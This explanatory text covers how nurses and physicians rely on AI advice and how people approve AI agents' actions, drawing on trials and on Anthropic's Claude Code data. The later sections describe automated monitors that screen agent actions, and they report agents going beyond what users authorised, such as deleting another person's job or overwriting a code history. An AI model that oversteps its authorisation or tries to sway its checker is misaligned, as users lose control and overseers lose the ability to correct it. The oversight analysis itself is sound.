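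Benk and Sokol discuss Guo and colleagues' framework as an example of how better mathematics could help. They object that it assumes people already know the value of each outcome, so it works only once someone has defined the problem. That is a real limit, but many workplace systems do have a defined task, such as detecting sepsis or faulty parts. Benk and Sokol accept that trust calibration is useful in those cases and say they don't consider trust irrelevant, so their claim is narrower than their title suggests.

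They also offer no experiment showing that people decide better when researchers judge the process instead of the result. They admit that judging the process is difficult, and that many people would find it absurd to call the injured hiker's choice a success. A hospital that stopped measuring results would not find out that its nurses resist only 24 of 80 wrong answers.

The critique is most useful before the measuring starts. When the hospital interviews experienced nurses about the cues they use, it can also ask which decisions an alert affects. It can then measure reliance for the decisions whose answers can be checked, but it shouldn't treat a good score on those as evidence about the rest.

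## Correcting too much and too little reliance

In the hospital's test, the nurses switched from a right answer to the system's wrong one in 56 of 80 records, and kept a wrong answer when the system was right in 46 of 230. Psychologists have many remedies for such errors, but few reduce both. The hospital therefore first has to find out which nurses make which error, and with which patients.

### Diagnosis before treatment

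If 40 of the 56 records concern surgical patients with a fast pulse, the nurses lack one fact about the system, which the hospital can tell them. If the errors involve all kinds of patients but come mainly from nurses in their first year, those nurses may need practice. If nurses do well in the test but confirm wrong alerts on the ward, they probably have the skill but not enough time, and lessons won't fix that.

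Experience only partly protects people from relying too much on AI. In 2023, Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. When the suggestion was right, the least and the most experienced radiologists both gave the correct rating about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, the least experienced were correct 20% of the time and the most experienced 46%.

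Averages can also hide where the errors are. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians working in dermatology each answered 16 questions, first alone and then again after seeing a language model's answer with passages from medical sources and judging whether each passage supported that answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Overall, they seemed about equally good at accepting right advice (64.3% of the cases where they had been wrong) and resisting wrong advice (64.6% of the cases where they had been right).

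The balance disappeared when the researchers separated the cases by citation. When physicians thought at least one passage supported a wrong answer, they resisted it in 8 of 23 cases, compared with 23 of 25 when they thought none did. They accepted 76.9% of right answers that seemed to have support and 34.0% of those that didn't. These physicians relied too much on wrong answers that seemed to have support and too little on right answers that didn't, so telling them to be more or less sceptical would have fixed one problem and worsened the other. The resistance figures come from only 48 decisions, and the researchers did not vary the citations at random, so differences between the questions may explain part of the gap.

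The hospital should also check that a problem found in the laboratory occurs on its wards. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomised trial in clinics, a statistical classifier could hardly distinguish the notes of physicians who had a chatbot's help from the notes of those who didn't. This is evidence against wholesale copying, but it can't prove that the physicians caught the chatbot's mistakes.

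### Why a warning can make decisions worse

The simplest response to over-reliance is to warn everyone that the system makes mistakes. A warning will probably make the hospital's nurses switch to the system's right answers less often, as well as its wrong ones, because they can barely tell the two apart.

Suppose their switching fell by a quarter, from 80% to 60% of the disagreements where the system is right and from 70% to 52.5% of those where it is wrong. The nurses would then wrongly switch in 42 records instead of 56, but they would also adopt only 138 of the system's 230 useful corrections instead of 184. They would avoid 14 errors and make 46 new ones, so their accuracy would fall from 82.8% to 79.6%. The remedy for over-reliance would have produced under-reliance. A campaign to encourage trust would raise accuracy in this example, because the system is right in most disagreements,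 but the nurses would catch even fewer of its mistakes.

To reduce both errors, a remedy has to help people distinguish good advice from bad, or change what they are asked to decide. In 2023, Magdalena Wischnewski, Nicole Krämer and Emmanuel Müller reviewed 96 studies that had tried to calibrate trust in automated systems. They found many promising ideas, but the effects were often hard to interpret because of how researchers had measured calibration. Several newer experiments report the two errors separately, and some use professionals as participants.

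### Stating accuracy and known limits

Telling nurses how often the system is right takes little effort and gives newcomers a sensible starting expectation. The figure should come from the hospital's own patients. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) cites an independent test of a sepsis model already in use. Given one patient with sepsis and one without, the model ranked the one with sepsis as higher risk only 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

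Even a correct overall accuracy figure doesn't show whether the AI is right about a particular patient. A known limit is more useful, because the nurse may be able to recognise when it applies. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (Ventura, Katzke and colleagues, 2026) compared the two kinds of information in a study of 418 members of the British public. Each participant saw 15 photographs of skin lesions, each with an AI's melanoma score, a reliability score and a map of the areas that had influenced the AI. All participants learned the system's overall accuracy beforehand, but the rest of the introduction differed between five groups. The first saw no example predictions, the second saw confident ones, the third saw unconfident ones, and the fourth and fifth saw one of each. The fifth group also learned that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph could change the AI's answer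 a great deal.

For each lesion, participants rated their trust and estimated the AI's accuracy, and the researchers measured how far these ratings were from its actual performance. Examples alone made no reliable difference. The group that learned about the limitation differed from the group without examples on only three of six performance measures for trust and four of six for estimated accuracy. A general trust questionnaire showed no effect after the researchers adjusted for differences such as participants' prior attitudes to AI. Participants never had to decide whether to follow the AI, so the effect on reliance is unknown.

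Knowing in general that AI makes mistakes does not protect professionals either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025, in which 44 physicians diagnosed six written cases with optional advice from GPT-4o. All had taken a 20-hour course that covered critical evaluation of AI output. The researchers put serious errors into the advice on three cases for half of the physicians. This group averaged 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning and the others 84.9%, a difference of 14 points after adjustment. Because everyone had taken the course, the trial can't show whether they would have done worse without it.

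A useful notice for the surgical ward would name a sign and an action, such as "A fast pulse after an operation often causes a false alert. Check the wound, the temperature and the latest blood results." Without the second sentence, nurses might start to dismiss every alert after surgery, including those for patients who do have sepsis.

### Showing confidence case by case

A system can also show a confidence level for each patient. If these levels are accurate, nurses know which alerts deserve a closer look, which can reduce over-reliance and under-reliance at the same time. Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues tested the effects of inaccurate confidence levels in *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, a study presented at the 2026 AAAI conference on artificial intelligence.

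In one study, 184 people solved 20 logic puzzles, first alone and then with advice from a simulated AI. The AI was right in ten puzzles and expressed high, medium or low confidence. Its confidence matched its accuracy in eight puzzles (high when it was right, low when it was wrong), was reversed in seven and was medium in five. The advice raised participants' accuracy by 20 percentage points when the confidence matched and by 2 when it was reversed.

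Reversed confidence made both errors more common. An odds ratio above 1 means that the error was more common than the right response. For rejecting right advice, the ratio was 0.54 with fitting confidence and 6.29 with reversed confidence. For giving up a right answer in favour of wrong advice, it was 0.14 with fitting confidence and 0.46 with reversed confidence. Participants also rated confident advice as more useful than hesitant advice, at an average of 2.48 against 1.87 out of 4. Whether the confidence was justified made much less difference to their ratings (2.21 when it was and 2.09 when it wasn't). Everyone saw the same puzzles and advice, so some of the effect may come from the particular puzzles. Few real systems are as misleading as one that reverses its confidence, but the result is a good reason to test confidence scores before showing them to users.

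Doctors can benefit from such cues too. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 physicians trained in AI six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1. The advice contained planted errors in three cases. Half of the physicians also saw the model's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a traffic light. The rating was the average from three language models of different families. This group scored 7.6 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The physicians received both cues together, so the trial can't show which one helped. Models trained on similar texts may also make the same mistake, so a wrong answer could be rated green.

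The hospital can calculate how selective a warning light has to be. Suppose a red light makes nurses always keep their own answer. In a disagreement where the system is wrong, this prevents an error 70% of the time, because the nurses would have resisted the other 30% anyway. In a disagreement where the system is right, it loses a correction 80% of the time. The light therefore improves decisions only if the share of marked disagreements in which the system is wrong exceeds

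0.80 ÷ (0.80 + 0.70) = 53%

Across all 310 disagreements the system is wrong in only 26%, so a light only somewhat better than chance would do harm. The light can be less accurate if red means "go and look at the patient", since a nurse at the bedside can still find that the alert was right, but the extra visits take time. Before release, the hospital should use data from past patients to check, separately for each ward, that alerts labelled 80% certain are right about 80% of the time.

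### Giving explanations

In theory, an explanation lets people check the reasoning behind an answer. An experiment in Linz by Leichtmann, Humer and colleagues, including Martina Mara of the Robopsychology Lab, supported this in 2023. On a virtual mushroom hunt, 410 people had to pick edible mushrooms and leave poisonous ones, using an app that identified mushrooms from photographs. Some saw explanations, which highlighted parts of the image and showed similar examples, and some received a lesson on how the AI worked. Those who saw explanations made better decisions and had better-calibrated trust. Neither the lesson nor knowing more about mushrooms made a difference.

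Later work with doctors suggests that the benefit depends on the form of the explanation. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026), 101 American radiologists diagnosed 20 cases from a short text and scans. One group worked without AI. The others saw a single diagnosis from GPT-4, a ranked list of five diagnoses with brief reasons, or one diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. Radiologists who saw the reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI. The list added only 2.5 points, which could be due to chance.

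When GPT-4's first choice was wrong, radiologists who saw the list of five diagnoses followed it in 63 to 80% of cases, depending on whether the accompanying explanation was correct. The researchers suspect that a list of five looks complete, so doctors stop thinking of other options. They also argue that step-by-step reasoning helps doctors find errors, but the evidence for this is weaker. Radiologists followed wrong diagnoses in 30% of cases when they saw the reasoning and in 25 to 31% when they saw a diagnosis alone. GPT-4 was also right more often when it reasoned step by step (80% of cases) than when it gave a single diagnosis (75%). Where all three formats were equally right or wrong, step-by-step reasoning had no significant advantage, although this comparison leaves out cases where the format may have mattered most.

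In other studies, explanations did not protect clinicians from biased AI advice. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the effect. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, showing physicians the model's reasoning did not reduce the influence of its biased answers. The dermatology citations may have failed for a similar reason. Physicians took a passage about the right disease as proof without checking that it answered the question.

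Explanations are most likely to help when checking them is quicker than solving the problem from scratch. The mushroom hunters could compare a highlighted area with the photograph. A nurse can check "lactate 3.8 at 02:10" by opening the blood results, but cannot check "the overall pattern suggests infection". Long explanations also take time to read. GPT-4's step-by-step answers averaged 189 words, compared with 63 for its single diagnoses. A nurse with four alerts waiting will not read four step-by-step answers, which would total about 750 words.

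### Asking for the person's own judgment first

A nurse who sees a sepsis alert before examining the patient may look for signs of sepsis and find them. If the nurse has to record an opinion before seeing the alert, the alert can't influence it. In 2021, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested this and similar interruptions, which they called cognitive forcing, with 199 people. The interruptions reduced over-reliance more than explanations did, but participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most.

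Whether doctors see the AI's analysis before or after writing their own has mattered less than expected. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) found that doctors with access to GPT-4 scored 76% and those without it 74%, although the model alone scored 92%. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026), a study of 70 American clinicians, tested a version of GPT-4 intended to improve on this by comparing its own analysis with the clinician's and criticising both. Those who saw the AI's analysis first scored 85%, and those who wrote their own first scored 82%. Clinicians scored 75% with conventional resources alone.

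The 3-point difference between the two orders could be chance, and the trial was designed to detect only differences of about 10 points or more. But on the final diagnosis and next steps, clinicians who saw the AI first scored 8.9 points higher. One possible reason is that the AI was very good at these cases, averaging 87% alone, so clinicians who held on to their own opinion were more likely to lower their score. The result might be different in a trial with more AI errors.

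The clinicians' opinions also influenced the AI. In a sample of cases where the clinician went first, the AI's supposedly independent analysis included all three of the clinician's initial diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% where the AI went first. A nurse who types "probably just dehydrated" may therefore get that guess repeated back instead of a second opinion. To avoid this, the system should produce its answer without access to the nurse's and keep it hidden until the nurse has answered.

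Having staff record their own judgment before they see the AI's output suits important, infrequent decisions where they are prone to over-rely on the AI, such as whether to move a patient to intensive care. It works badly for forty alerts a night, because nurses in a hurry would type anything to reach the next screen, and those who took the question seriously might cling to their first answer.

### Practice on known errors

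People can also learn to recognise a system's mistakes by encountering some in training. In a 2008 experiment by Bahner, Hüper and Manzey, 24 people ran a simulated industrial process with an automated adviser. Those who had experienced its failures during training later checked its advice more thoroughly. This kind of practice is more demanding than looking at examples, which had no reliable effect in Ventura and colleagues' study.

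The hospital could give each nurse thirty past records in which the system made its typical mistakes or avoided them. The nurse decides on each case, learns the outcome at once and sees which sign could have shown the right answer. A patient with a fast pulse after surgery but no infection should appear next to one with the same pulse and sepsis. If the system were wrong in every practice case, nurses would learn only to reject alerts.

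Whether this makes professionals better at telling right advice from wrong is still uncertain. In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026), 185 medical students heard a lecture on AI's limits and then worked on a practice case with a chatbot. Their diagnoses became more accurate after they used the chatbot, which shows that it helped with that case. But testing the training would require a comparison group that didn't receive it and cases in which the chatbot was wrong.

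Practice works best against mistakes that follow a visible pattern. If the system fails for reasons that nurses can't see, practice can't teach them when to doubt it. Training also takes nurses away from the ward, and the hospital has to repeat it when an update changes the system's mistakes.

### Feedback on results

A nurse who never learns what happened to a patient cannot correct a mistaken view of the system. Participants in Ventura and colleagues' study showed no sign of better calibration over 15 cases, but nobody told them which lesions were cancerous, so they could observe how the AI behaved but not how often it was right.

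Raw experience can mislead too. Suppose 85% of alerts are right and each nurse handles five in a shift. About 44% of nurses (0.85⁵) will see no wrong alerts and 16% will see at least two, so a single shift can make the same system look perfect or poor. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey showed in 2015 that people who see an algorithm make mistakes often abandon it, even when it does better than a human. However, *Trust and Calibration in AI-mediated Decision Support under Conditions of Risk*, a synthesis of earlier studies, found that people who report less trust after an error do not consistently rely on the system less.

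Monthly totals for the whole ward are therefore better than stories about single patients. A useful summary would include both how many confirmed alerts were false and how many dismissed alerts were for patients who turned out to have sepsis. Reporting only the false alerts would push nurses towards dismissing more. To produce these totals, the hospital needs reliable outcomes for all alerts, including dismissed ones, and doctors' time to review them. Nurses also need to know that managers won't use the totals to punish individuals, or they may confirm every alert to protect themselves.

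Some systems also let users correct their output, which can affect how users see the system. *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust* (Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan, 2026) reports three experiments on this. In the first, 107 people reviewed 90 images from a simulated face detector that was right 80% of the time. Some only marked each result as right or wrong, while others also had to redraw the boxes around the faces. The researchers told some participants that the system was learning from them, although it never changed.

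The paper concludes that correcting obvious errors lowers trust and perceived accuracy, as an earlier version of the experiment had found. The expanded experiment supports this only weakly. Trust did not differ significantly between the groups, and the difference in estimated accuracy was borderline (p = 0.050). However, people who redrew boxes thought the system had worsened more than the other participants did. In all groups, estimates of its accuracy fell between the first round and the last, although its actual accuracy was constant. When the task was to judge which words revealed a text's topic, which is partly a matter of opinion, corrections had no such effect, and participants thought the system was improving even though its accuracy was again constant. A hospital that asks nurses to correct the system's explanations should therefore also show them how often it is right, because their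 impressions may drift in either direction.

### Changing who does what

With all of these remedies, nurses still have to decide whether to accept the system's answer. If they can't tell right alerts from wrong ones even with practice and a well-designed screen, the hospital can give them a different part of the work.

A Swedish trial of breast screening did this on a large scale. Two radiologists normally read every mammogram in Sweden. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, randomly assigned 105,934 women to either this standard double reading or a new procedure. In the new procedure, an AI sorted the mammograms by risk to determine whether one radiologist or two would read them, and also helped the radiologists detect cancers. About 90% of the mammograms sorted this way went to a single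 reader, according to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*.

Screening with AI detected 80.5% of cancers, while standard reading detected 73.8%. Radiologists correctly cleared 98.5% of healthy women in both groups. Cancers that appeared between screenings were slightly rarer with AI, at 1.55 per 1,000 women compared with 1.76, but that difference could be due to chance. Sánchez reports that the radiologists' reading workload fell by 44% with AI.

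The doctors' trials tested whether individuals would spot bad advice. In the screening trial, the AI determined which images a second radiologist read, and at least one radiologist read every image. The result is strong evidence for the arrangement as a whole, because it comes from ordinary screening and real cancers instead of written cases. It can't show how much the sorting and the help with detection each contributed, or how well the radiologists resisted the AI's mistakes. The trial also didn't measure deaths from breast cancer or the detection of harmless tumours.

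The sepsis system allows a similar change. Alerts with a very high risk score could go straight to the doctor, without waiting for a confirmation that adds little. For borderline alerts, the nurse could report bedside signs that the system can't detect, and the doctor could combine these with the score. Nurses would have fewer alerts to confirm, which would also reduce fatigue from constant requests for approval.

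One risk of the change is that the thresholds may not suit the local patients. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* describes running Google's mammography system at 12 British sites without letting it affect care. The new images differed enough from the earlier ones to require new thresholds. People may also lose skills they no longer practise. Sánchez cites a study of colonoscopy in which doctors working without AI found precancerous growths in 28.4% of patients before they began using AI routinely and in 22.4% afterwards. This was a single before-and-after comparison, so other changes may explain the drop. The hospital can guard against skill loss by having nurses assess some patients without the system, and against a bad threshold by reviewing a random sample of patients for whom the system raised no alert.

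| What the hospital finds | Remedy to try first | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Nurses accept wrong alerts of one recognisable kind | State the limit with a sign to check, then practise on matched cases | They dismiss right alerts that look similar |
| Errors of both kinds, with no pattern nurses can see | Show confidence for each patient, once tests confirm that it is accurate | Misplaced confidence makes both errors worse |
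| Nurses accept claims they could easily check | Give short explanations that link to the evidence | Evidence on the right topic passes for proof |
| Nurses judge well alone but give way to the system | Ask for their judgment first in important cases | They cling to a wrong first answer |
| Nurses reject right alerts after a memorable failure | Report totals for both kinds of error | They start to accept everything |
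| Nurses lack time, or can't improve on the system | Change who does what | Poor thresholds and loss of skill |

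## When people must approve an AI agent's actions

If the hospital replaces its sepsis alerts with an AI agent, the agent may need a nurse's approval before it orders a blood test or requests a bed.

When an agent chooses an action, the software around it checks the action against a list of rules before anything happens. The rules usually let harmless actions, such as reading a file, go ahead immediately, and may forbid some others. For the rest, the software pauses the agent and asks a person to approve a request, such as "Order blood culture, bed 14". If the person approves, the software carries out the action; otherwise, it tells the agent that the request was refused, and the agent may try something else. Many products also let the person approve all later requests of the same kind with one click.

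Requiring a nurse's approval protects patients only if the nurse reads the request and can judge the action from it. For example, the request "Order blood culture, bed 14" wouldn't show the nurse that the agent had opened the record of another patient with the same surname.

### How consent becomes a habit

Programmers were the first to use agents on a large scale, so most of the evidence comes from them. For a long time, Claude Code, a programming agent from the AI company Anthropic, asked users for approval by default before it ran a command or changed a file. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approved 97% of these requests but rejected 39% of the whole plans that the agent presented for approval. An earlier article, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the approval rate for single requests at 93% and described "approval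 fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

People who approve an agent's actions miss harmful requests partly because such requests are rare. In 2005, the psychologists Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner had people search for tools in a simplified version of baggage screening. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Harmful requests are at least that rare for an approver, and every harmless request makes it more reasonable to expect that the next will be harmless too.

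The other cause is the number of requests. If a nurse has six patients and the agent makes 15 requests per patient each shift, the nurse receives 90 requests. Spending a minute checking each one against the patient's record would take an hour and a half. Approving each after a five-second glance would take less than eight minutes.

In October 2026, *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reported that by August the company's interactive agents worked six hours for every hour its employees worked. The ratio leaves out agents that run entirely on their own, as the Chinese financial news outlet 华尔街见闻 points out in *Anthropic发布内部就业报告*. Even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produce.

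*Anthropic and the changing nature of work* (Hochstein, 2026) lists the average weekly reading time as 12 hours in marketing and communications, 26 in legal and policy work, 43 in finance and 424 in engineering and research, which is more than the 168 hours in a week. The estimates assume a reading speed of 250 words a minute, so an engineer's agents produce an average of more than six million words a week.

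Nobody needs to read every line of a program's test results, so these figures exaggerate the necessary work. Anthropic also builds the agents and is an extreme case. But its employees still have to decide what to read, and the agents don't help them much. One engineer complained that agents raise trivial and serious problems with the same alarm, comparing them to a juice box that needs opening and a bleeding finger. Time pressure adds to the problem. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’*, reported from the same study that agents spent 80% of the elapsed time in sessions waiting for a person. A manager who sees that figure may want people to answer faster, and the easiest way to do that is to read less. Hochstein notes that the study doesn't discuss whether keeping the agents busy matters to the business.

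### Why an approval rate proves little

Anthropic takes the 97% approval rate as a sign that many users click without reading. They may well do so, but the rate alone can't establish it. If one request in 1,000 were harmful, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of requests, almost the same as someone who approved them all without reading.

A lower approval rate isn't reassuring either. Someone who approves 97% of 1,000 requests denies 30, and at most one of those can be the harmful request. The other 29, or all 30, may be actions the person found clumsy or wanted to do differently.

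The comparison with plans has the same weakness. Users may reject plans more often because they read them more carefully, or because a plan contains more choices to disagree with. Neither figure measures how many harmful actions users stopped.

### Testing attention with planted errors

A planted-error test directly measures whether reviewers catch bad requests. The tester mixes requests known to be wrong with real ones and counts how many of the wrong ones the reviewers deny. Airport security uses the same idea when software adds pictures of weapons to the X-ray images of real bags.

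Anthropic ran such a test with 1,053 paid professional testers, who worked on programming tasks in an environment built for the study. They knew someone was evaluating them but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it had no effect, because only the displayed text had changed.

The testers caught the command in 143 cases, or 13.6%. They caught about 17% early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automatic check caught 937 of the same commands, or 89%.

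These results are much stronger evidence of inattention than the approval rate, but the figures may not hold for ordinary work. The testers were not risking their own projects, so they may have been less careful than people working on their own code. Some of the fall from 17% to 5% could also come from differences between people, since those who got through 50 requests before the planted one may have clicked faster from the start. Anthropic sells the agent and benefits when customers let it run for longer, so other organisations have good reason to repeat the test with their own staff.

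The hospital could plant 50 wrong requests over 100 nurse shifts, or about one for every 180 real requests if each shift has 90. A much higher share would put the nurses on guard. The errors should resemble those that agents make in practice. In one case from Anthropic's incident log, a user asked an agent to cancel "my job" and the agent tried to delete the job with the most similar name, which could have belonged to someone else. A similar error in the hospital would be an order meant for one Mrs Novak but entered for another.

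Suppose the nurses catch 30 of the 50, or 60%. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 46% to 72%, so the hospital can't tell whether its nurses catch slightly less than half of such errors or nearly three-quarters. If they caught 120 of 200, the interval would narrow to between 53% and 67%. Both intervals assume that each planted error is an independent trial. If a few nurses received most of them, the real uncertainty would be larger.

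The hospital should also count how many harmless requests the nurses deny. It must ensure that approving a planted request does nothing, and the screen should show that the request was a test as soon as the nurse has answered, before anyone acts on false information about a patient. Managers should tell the nurses about the tests beforehand. They can't use the results to grade individuals, because each nurse would see too few planted errors.

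### What experienced users do

People who have worked with an agent for months approve fewer actions one by one. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) reported that Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. Among users with 750 sessions, the share was over 40%.

Experienced users in the study also interrupted the agent more often. Users with about ten sessions interrupted 5% of turns, and more experienced users about 9%. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.

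Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise. Newcomers check each action before it runs, so they rarely need to interrupt. Experienced users let the agent work, watch what it does and step in when something goes wrong. On this reading, experienced users direct their attention better because they no longer check hundreds of harmless commands.

The figures are also consistent with people becoming complacent after months without an accident. The change of method alone would cause some rise in interruptions, because a user who dislikes an action can deny the request in manual mode but has to interrupt the agent in automatic mode. A turn without approvals may also run longer, which leaves more time to interrupt it. Anthropic adds that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input, and that the product's default settings pushed newcomers towards approving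 each action.

Some reasons for interrupting an agent are better evidence of attention than others. Anthropic had Claude classify a sample of 500,000 interruptions. In 32%, users supplied missing technical context or a correction. In 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. In another 7%, users had enough help to continue alone. A correction suggests that the user was following the work, but a user can notice that an agent is slow without reading anything it has done. The sample doesn't separate new users from experienced ones.

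To decide between the two readings, researchers would need to know which turns contained a harmful action. Suppose 20 of 1,000 turns do. New users stop ten of the 20, some by denying a request and some by interrupting. Experienced users interrupt 90 turns, so their interruption rate is 9% regardless of how many of those turns are harmful. If 15 are harmful, their attention has improved. If only four are, and the other 86 interruptions concern slow progress and changes of mind, experienced users protect themselves less well than new users.

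The comparison should also follow the same people over time, because anyone who reaches 750 sessions has chosen to stay with the product and may have trusted it more from the start. The tasks should be equally hard. The researchers should also record how long after a harmful step the user interrupted the agent, since stopping it after it has deleted files does not protect them. The cleanest design would randomly assign experienced users to manual or automatic approval and plant the same errors in both groups.

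A hospital should be cautious about applying the optimistic reading to its own staff, even if it proves right for programmers. Programmers can run a program to see whether it works, and can usually return to an earlier version, but a nurse can't test an agent's decision to request a bed that way. Anthropic acknowledges that the shift towards watching and intervening may be slower, or take another form, in fields where checking the work takes as much expertise as doing it.

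People are also less involved in the individual steps of complex work. Anthropic studied single actions by agents its customers had built and found some human involvement in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on highly complex ones. Both figures are upper limits, because the method sometimes detected human involvement where there was none.

### Fewer and larger approvals

The hospital can reduce the number of requests by asking nurses to approve a whole plan at once. Instead of eight separate requests, the nurse would read one proposal: take blood cultures, measure lactate, tell the doctor on call, and ask for an intensive care bed if the lactate is above 4. The nurse can see how the steps fit together and add anything the agent doesn't know, such as that the family has already declined intensive care.

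An approved plan can't cover everything the agent later does. If the laboratory rejects a sample, the agent may improvise, and the nurse's approval then seems to cover an action nobody has read. The software should pause the agent whenever it departs from the plan, but this is hard to automate because it requires a judgment about what the person meant to allow. In one of Anthropic's examples, a user told an agent to clean up a proposed code change, and the agent tried to overwrite the project's history. The user had asked for the cleanup but hadn't agreed to that method.

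### Approval by risk

Another way to cut requests is to require approval only where a mistake would do serious or lasting harm. Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of the actions it sampled from customers' agents were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. If only those needed approval, a person would see eight requests per 1,000 actions and could consider each one carefully.

Some programmers already divide their work in a similar way. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes an engineer, Kai, who chooses how to approve an agent's actions based on who would bear the consequences. He lets an automatic check handle approvals for all the code he writes, but goes back to reading each action himself when the agent reviews other teams' code on his behalf.

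In the hospital, the agent could read a record without approval. A blood test would need a quick confirmation, and a nurse would have to open the record before approving a request to move a patient or change a drug. The hospital has to set these requirements carefully, because even a harmless action like reading a record can lead to harm if the record belongs to the wrong patient. The approval screen for a serious action should show the patient's identity and the evidence the agent used, so that the nurse can catch an error from an earlier step.

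### Automatic screening

A second AI system can also check actions in place of a person. Anthropic made this "auto mode" the default for many Claude Code users in August 2026. A quick filter, tuned to err towards flagging, looks at each action that simpler rules haven't already allowed. If it flags the action, a slower check assesses whether the user authorised it. The checker receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't persuade it to make a bad decision. When the checker blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer alternative. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the software goes back to asking the user for approval.

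In the test with planted commands, the screening's catch rate stayed level however long the session lasted, while the testers' fell. The screening did less well on harder cases. Anthropic tried an earlier version on 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted, and it missed 17%. With so few cases, the true rate could be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses, it detected the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to. It also blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions.

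At these rates, if 100 out of 100,000 actions were harmful, the checker would stop 83 of them and let 17 through, and would also block about 400 harmless actions. People who caught 13.6%, as Anthropic's testers did, would stop 14 and let 86 through. The rates come from different tests, so the comparison is rough, but the gap is large.

The same calculation suggests that a human reviewer would be more useful checking only the actions the software blocks. About one in six of those 483 actions would be harmful, compared with one in 1,000 of the original requests. The reviewer would have far less to read and would find harmful actions often enough to stay alert. Few of the blocked actions may need human review at all. Cursor, which makes another programming tool, reports that its checker blocks about 4% of the actions it examines, but that only about 7% of chats interrupt the user even once,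 because the agent can often find another way.

This arrangement does nothing about the harmful actions the checker misses. Anthropic's testers caught only six of the 116 planted commands that the automatic check let through, so having a tired person review what the checker allowed would have raised the total catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%. Reviewers who handle fewer requests might do better, but the experiment didn't test that.

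Evidence from real use is encouraging but weaker. Anthropic examined sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Among those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. However, users chose their own mode, and the two groups may have been doing different work. The harm was also graded by an AI model. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

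### Sampling afterwards and stopping midway

For actions that people can undo, the hospital can let the agent proceed and have someone review a random sample later. With no patient waiting, the reviewer can spend ten minutes on a case instead of ten seconds. But random samples often miss rare errors. If one action in 1,000 is harmful, a reviewer who checks 300 has only a 26% chance of finding one. The hospital should add cases that are more likely to contain errors, such as runs in which the agent changed its plan, and keep some random ones to find unexpected problems.

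A later review can't recall a message the agent has already sent, so someone must also be able to stop the agent while it works. A stop button only works if someone is watching, understands what the agent is doing and has the authority to halt it. Some actions take less than a second, which is too fast for anyone to stop. The software can delay these briefly, for example by holding a message to the doctor in a queue for two minutes, although an urgent warning shouldn't wait.

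Stopping an agent partway through a task can cause harm. If it has cancelled a patient's old antibiotic but not yet ordered the new one, stopping it leaves the patient with neither. Designers need to decide in advance which steps should be completed together, and the screen should show the nurse which steps are unfinished.

The best arrangement for the hospital is probably to have nurses approve the few actions that could seriously harm a patient, reviewers sample the rest, and an automatic check screen everything. Planted errors would show whether nurses still catch mistakes when they approve actions. If the hospital keeps a separate approval for every action, some staff will probably look for ways to switch the requests off. Claude Code users did this, starting a quarter of interactive sessions with the permission checks bypassed.

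### What EU law requires

The European Union's AI Act contains rules on human oversight for "high-risk" systems, which include many of those used in employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement. Article 14 mainly concerns providers, the companies that supply the systems. They must design a system so that the people who oversee it can do their job, as far as is appropriate and proportionate. The law firms Mishcon de Reya and activeMind.legal reproduce the list of what overseers must be able to do:

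- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for faults and unexpected behaviour
- remain aware of "automation bias", the tendency to rely on its output automatically or too much
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or bring it to a halt in a safe state with a stop button or similar procedure

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers, the organisations that use the systems, to follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Deployers must also monitor the system. If its use may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights, they must inform the provider and the authorities and suspend use, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing.

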